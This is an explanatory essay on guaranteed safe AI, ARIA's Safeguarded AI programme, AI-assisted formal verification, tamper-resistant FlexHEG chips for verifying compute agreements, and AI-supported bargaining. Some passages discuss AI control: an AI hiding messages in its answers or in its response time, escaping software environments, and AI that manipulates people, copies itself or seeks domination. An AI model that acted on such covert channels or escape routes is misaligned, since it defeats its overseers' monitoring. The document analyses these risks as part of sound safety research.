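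Ammann says a model can be imprecise and still be sound, meaning that everything it predicts is true. A model that predicts only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees is vague, but it is enough to prove that the machine will not reach 60. To be safe, a model should overestimate what might happen. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell through the proteins on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus cannot infect people, and there is no need to simulate a human body. The test would also block some useful gene therapies.

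This shows that Dickson set the bar too high, but the test would still need very reliable predictions of how proteins interact. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting a dangerous sequence directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In the comments on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the GSAI paper, described a more modest safeguard. A biosafety board would list permitted sequences, and the synthesis machine would be proven to make only those. The proof would cover only the machine's behavior, so the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

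One commenter, who had attended the workshop where the GSAI paper was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that sound models of this kind could be informative enough to be useful. A model that allows for any temperature is sound but proves nothing. The best example in Ammann's post of a simplified model that works comes from a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot. Its designers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to win some of its matches against people. Ammann acknowledges that the model's error has no proven limit.

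The same commenter liked runtime monitoring but thought it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor tests whether that model still fits. But the objection suggests that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name, as another commenter who works on GSAI also felt. Dickson had written that it would be much more reasonable to claim only rough estimates of failure rates. Once engineers allow for errors in the world model, even a proven bound becomes an estimate of what will happen in reality, though its assumptions are clearly stated.

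### "Nobody can fully specify safety"

Critics also doubt that anyone can write down what "safe" means. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot that must never misinform people. A genuine photograph can mislead out of context, and the developer cannot know where a user will post the chatbot's answer. A simple, measurable stand-in for harm is also risky, because it may work well in ordinary cases and fail once a capable system starts to optimise for it.

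Ammann replies that GSAI does not need a complete account of human values. Engineers can specify which states a particular system must never enter, such as a temperature or voltage above some limit, and state separately what they want it to achieve. AI tools can help them find gaps in a draft specification by producing surprising cases it would allow. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its research agenda, and argues that securing only the parts people can define would still substantially reduce the ways AI agents could exploit a system.

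She concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It works best where the science is solid and small errors do not quickly grow into large ones. Her examples include electricity grids, supply chains and research processes. She expects many narrow applications to add up to broad protection, especially if they secure infrastructure that a hostile person or AI system might attack.

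The sceptical commenter from the workshop was frustrated that advocates talk about well-understood, closed settings when they argue that GSAI is feasible, but about the urgent need for guarantees on powerful general systems when they argue that it is important. The criticism is fair, because Ammann presents GSAI as a way to contain AI that might manipulate people, copy itself to other computers or improve itself. Another commenter asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, and how much valuable work would be left if people used such AI only for tasks they could formally verify.

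Part of Ammann's answer is to restrict what the AI can communicate. If a problem provably has only one correct solution, the AI can either give it or decline, so it cannot hide a message in its choice of answer. A commenter noted that it might still send information through its response time. The restriction also rules out most of what people now use AI for, since there is no single correct business plan or essay. Hatfield-Dodds expects such limited systems to lose out to more general ones. He adds that a trivial program can turn an AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

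### "AI will not help soon enough"

Formal verification has always been expensive. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that for most software, bugs are expected to cost less than proving their absence, partly because users bear much of the damage. Ammann's case for GSAI depends on AI making verification much cheaper. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but thought modelling and specification were the real difficulty. He expected major help with those only from AI far beyond human ability, and thought that by then it would be too late.

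Ammann cited miniF2F, a benchmark of mathematical problems on which AI systems' success rate had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. Progress since then has been far greater. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

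AI has also made proofs about ordinary software much easier to produce. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the libraries' compiled code. In December 2025, Kleppmann wrote that a human specialist still had to guide such work, but expected full automation within a few years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, finds it hard to deny that AI has now made formal verification mainstream.

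Ammann was therefore right that AI would soon transform proof-writing, and it did not take the superintelligence that Dickson thought might be necessary. But Dickson had already granted that proofs would get easier. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated exactly in one line, and proving it requires no world model because it is about numbers. Software is nearly as well suited to proof because a program is already a formal object. Neither result shows that AI can produce a reliable model of a power grid or a virus.

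Making proofs easier to produce is not enough to close that gap. Suppose engineers specify that a machine must stay below 90 degrees, but one of its parts melts at 80. An AI system could prove that the controller meets the specification, and the part might still melt. If the limit is right but the sensor sits too far from the hottest part, the world model is wrong, and the machine could overheat despite the proof. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts the match between the verified model and the real system as part of the quality of the evidence. Keles similarly points out that formally verified software can still have bugs.

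AI can help find some of these mistakes. Engineers can ask it to work out what a specification would allow, and they may notice that this includes running the machine at 85 degrees. They can repeat this check many more times when each proof takes little work. But they have to know that 85 degrees is dangerous, which they learn by measuring real machines. Ammann does not want to automate world modelling completely, because an AI system could introduce errors or deliberately mislead its users. She wants narrow AI tools to assist human experts, who would still audit the result.

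In her programme thesis for ARIA, Ammann (2026) writes that the ability to verify software has not kept pace with the AI agents that now write it. Automated provers can speed up the checking, but people still have to decide what each program should do, and that work may become the bottleneck. Mistakes in a specification also become more dangerous as AI becomes more capable, because a system that searches through more plans is more likely to find one that meets every written requirement and still does harm.

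## What could verified software, trusted chips and AI-assisted cooperation do for society?

Safeguarded AI, the £59 million ARIA programme that Ammann directs, began in 2024 as an attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. It has since given up building specialised AI systems, and now funds open-source verification tools and their use in protecting important software from hackers.

### From a gatekeeper to a toolkit

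The original plan centred on what ARIA called a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Mathematicians and computer scientists would develop languages for writing world models and specifications. A non-profit would receive a single £18 million grant to develop the machine learning, and other teams would test the results on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. In a talk about the programme, Ammann argued that "strategic narrowness", meaning AI built for one domain with quantitative guarantees, might be the key to AI that is both safe and transformative. The programme also had the political aim of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

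ARIA stopped the machine learning work when it had barely begun. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably turn down every applicant for the £18 million, because he expected general-purpose models to acquire the necessary abilities anyway. The officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" They did, and moved the money to the tools.

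In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its applications work, which would have funded more projects on physical systems such as power grids. First-phase projects could run to their planned end. In one, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

ARIA attributed its change of plan to the unexpected speed of AI progress, which had falsified its hypothesis that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. A gatekeeper can only restrain AI that people have to access through it. In her May 2026 thesis for ARIA, Ammann gives a second reason, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Zac Hatfield-Dodds had predicted that limited AI systems would lose out to general ones, and ARIA in effect accepted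 part of his argument by changing its plan.

ARIA renumbered the programme's technical areas at the same time, which makes its older documents confusing. Technical Area 2 used to cover machine learning and now covers applications, which were previously Technical Area 3. Technical Area 1 still covers the tools.

Ammann wants these tools to let many AI agents work on proofs together. Existing proof software suits people who write files one at a time. She imagines something closer to a shared database, which would accept a theorem only if its proof passed a check. Agents could work on their own copies in parallel, and if two of their changes conflicted, the database would identify the requirement they had broken.

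The tools should also handle physical systems that are too complicated for an ordinary proof. An engineer can show that a swinging pendulum will come to rest without calculating every swing, by finding a quantity that keeps falling until the pendulum stops. This quantity, in this case energy, is called a Lyapunov function. Nobody could write one by hand for a power grid run by a neural network, but an AI system might learn one, and a small trusted program could then check it.

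### Proofs against hackers

In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann (2026) explains why she chose cybersecurity as the first test. AI models have found thousands of flaws in widely used software, including one that had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. But an attacker can exploit a flaw at once, while the operator of a water plant may have to wait for a maintenance window or work around old equipment to fix it. Each fix also removes only one flaw, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of them.

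The obstacle to verifying software has been the labour it takes. Researchers spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the small core of an operating system, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI has started to reduce that labour. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Ordinary models produced verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, but only 44 and 27 per cent in two others. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

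That theorem covers files that the program compressed itself. An attacker would be more likely to send a malformed file, and engineers would need a separate specification for how the program should handle it. Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. One aim is to stop AI agents from escaping the software environments they run in. Another is to protect code used on millions of Android devices. Under the terms of the call, teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent red team attacks their work at the end of each one. ARIA has not published any results, so the projects can't yet show whether AI-written proofs protect software in everyday use. The best precedent is a programme that DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers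 built verified flight software, including for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break.

Most current attacks don't require anything so sophisticated. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but found that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. None of the weaknesses were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency's examples include a forgotten key and an unprotected connection between programs, which AI can now find in minutes.

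Formal verification deals with flaws in the software itself, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives memory errors, badly implemented cryptography and faulty login checks as examples. A company that leaves a key exposed gains little from a verified operating system, because an attacker can use the key to log in. For most organisations, then, the cheapest protection today is to follow basic security practices, such as keeping keys secret, and verified software would mainly help against attackers who can get past those measures.

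Such attackers may appear soon. On 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that the testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours.

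Good practice is also becoming harder to keep up. In a speech reported by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the agency's chief executive said that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. Verified software would reduce this work most in components that thousands of organisations share. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send data they used to send through dedicated wires. An operator could install one without replacing the old equipment behind it.

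### Chips that can prove how people use them

Verified software helps an organisation protect itself. It does less for two rivals who would each accept a limit on AI if they could be sure the other was keeping to it. Inspectors could check, but they might also learn military or commercial secrets. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple propose building these checks into the chip. Dalrymple came up with the original concept.

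A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) device has two main parts, a small computer called the guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure. The processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. The enclosure surrounds both the processor and the chip. If someone tries to open it, a tamper detector wipes the secrets inside, including the private key the device uses to sign its statements. Optionally, the device can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

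Suppose two countries agree that nobody may train an AI model with more than 1,000 units of computation. A company trains one on four devices, which record 200, 250, 150 and 300 units. The guarantee processors exchange these figures in encrypted form, add them to get 900, and issue a signed statement that the total was below 1,000. The other country can check the signature, but it doesn't learn the exact total or anything else about the model. The countries could also have the devices stop any training run that reaches the limit.

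In August 2025 Ammann and Dalrymple made a commercial case for the same technology in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. They compared the technology to the odometer, which made people more willing to buy used cars by letting sellers prove how far a car had travelled. Similarly, an AI company could prove that its model had passed a safety test without giving the tester the model.

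But the signed total covers only the devices that took part. If the company did further training on ordinary chips elsewhere, the total would be accurate but misleading. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect that governments would also have to monitor chip factories and keep a register of powerful chips. Computation is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do, so the countries would have to lower the limit as training methods became more efficient.

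### Could anyone trust the chips?

The main technical worry is tampering. Dishonest sellers learned to wind odometers back, and a FlexHEG device would have to withstand a government with physical possession of the chip and years to work on it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but accept that early ones may be less secure. To guard against hidden backdoors, they want the whole design to be open source, and they suggest that experts from each side take sample devices apart and compare them with the published plans.

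The essay for the Institute for Progress proposes a three-year programme, costing around $30 million, to build a mature prototype that industry would then have to turn into a product. Replacing or adapting chips already in use would be a further expense, and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* points out that this becomes harder as manufacturers make more of them.

Petrie and colleagues suggest starting with existing products. When they wrote in April 2025, some AI chips could already encrypt their work and prove certain facts about their security. These features did not yet cover jobs that ran on several chips at once, such as training a leading model. The first systems might therefore add a modified network card to each server and rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical protection.

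Who sets a chip's rules matters even more than the engineering. The chip's owner could control them, or several governments could have to sign any change. Requiring those signatures would make it hard for one country to abandon an agreement or turn the system against another. But the designers suggest that a chip should stop working if it misses a regular security update, perhaps every three months. Anyone whose signature the updates require could then shut down other people's chips by refusing to sign.

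Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation could be badly abused. They argue that requiring several major states to approve each rule would limit the rules to matters of shared concern. That protects states from one another but gives citizens little protection if all of those states want to suppress the same kind of speech.

They also argue that devices that verify compliance but don't enforce it would give governments no new coercive power, which seems too optimistic. Governments can already threaten to punish companies that break a rule, and the threat becomes much more effective once every company can prove what it has done, because refusing to supply the proof looks like guilt. The stronger reply to concerns about coercion is that governments frightened of AI will probably impose some form of oversight anyway, and FlexHEG would reveal less than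 an inspector with full access.

A chip also cannot detect why someone wants a result. The same search for flaws in a bank's software could help the bank repair them or help a thief exploit them. The system would therefore be better suited to rules about the computation itself, such as limits on the size of a training run, than to rules about people's intentions.

Whether rivals would keep to an agreement depends partly on how quickly they could detect cheating. Petrie and colleagues report a simple model in which an agreement is stable if a side that cheats has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race that follows, uncoordinated development carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and neither side considers victory more than about 1.5 times as good as the agreement.

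For a rough calculation with these figures, suppose the agreement is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. Cheating then has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, barely more than staying in. If faster detection cuts the chance of winning to 50 per cent, the value falls to about 0.68. But for a government that values victory at 2, cheating at the original odds is worth 1.35, so good chips would not deter it unless they also gave its rival time to respond.

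### Domination and chaos

In January 2026, Ammann discussed two possible AI catastrophes, domination and chaos, on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The conversation covered rogue AI and runaway competition. On a natural reading, domination means one AI system or group controls everyone else, and chaos means nobody can restrain competition and conflict. Protecting against one can increase the risk of the other. An authority that could switch off any AI chip could prevent a dangerous race, but it could also dominate. Without such an authority, agreements are harder to enforce.

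Ammann's hopes depend on a slow take-off, in which AI becomes more powerful gradually enough for societies to adapt. Her topics include coalitions of people and AI systems, computer systems that give defenders an advantage over attackers, and AI-supported bargaining. Resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from accidents, misuse and attacks, has the benefit of not requiring everyone to agree. For example, a water company can install a verified firewall without waiting for a treaty, and doing so gives nobody power over anyone else.

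Ammann's thesis for ARIA is more specific about bargaining. Somebody has to decide how much risk a safety specification should allow, and the people it affects will disagree. She wants research into ways for them to deliberate, and into mathematical methods for combining their preferences even when some of those preferences are uncertain.

The best-known method of this kind comes from the mathematician John Nash. For each option, it works out how much each side would gain compared with having no deal, then multiplies the two gains. It picks the option with the largest product. Suppose an electricity company and local residents are choosing between two safety rules. The first is worth 8 to the company and 2 to the residents, and the second is worth 5 to each. If both sides would get nothing without a deal, the products are 16 and 25, so the method picks the second rule. If the company could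 get 4 without a deal and the residents still nothing, the company's gains fall to 4 and 1. The products become 8 and 5, so the method picks the first rule.

AI could help people find such compromises by considering far more options than human negotiators can. But the example shows that a bargain reflects how much each side needs the other. If companies and governments come to need people less, as *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts, better bargaining tools will, on their own, produce deals that favour the companies and governments.

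Good bargains also depend on people understanding what they are agreeing to, so part of the thesis concerns "AI for epistemics", meaning AI that helps people reason and find out what is true. Ammann wants tools that help people put their goals into words and that draw attention to hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. She also wants to make scientific models in fields such as epidemiology and climate science easier to audit. She suggests that verifiers in these fields may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. For example, if one part of an epidemic model used an infectious period of five days and another part used ten, a verifier could catch the conflict but could not detect that both figures were wrong.

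### Who would still be able to refuse?

If Safeguarded AI succeeds, organisations will be able to use AI in work where people now have to supervise every step. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about institutions that no longer need people, and this use of AI could add to that problem. Ammann's thesis for ARIA addresses the problem in a short passage on stewardship. She asks whether institutions can adopt the technology while people keep their present means of making those institutions serve them. She treats this as an open research question, and asks which arrangements would let people hold such systems to account and contest what they do.

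Under her plan, people would still write and audit the specifications, and she wants a small human team to steer and check a much larger fleet of AI agents. That may be enough to catch errors, but a small team is easier to pressure or replace than a large workforce. Control-room staff at an electricity company, for example, could refuse an order to cut off a district where people were protesting. A verified controller would carry out whatever its specification allowed, and a government that could rewrite the specification would no longer need the staff. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any change, much as FlexHEG could require several states to sign a new rule, would restore part of the check that staff provided by being able to refuse, for as long as those bodies answered to the public.
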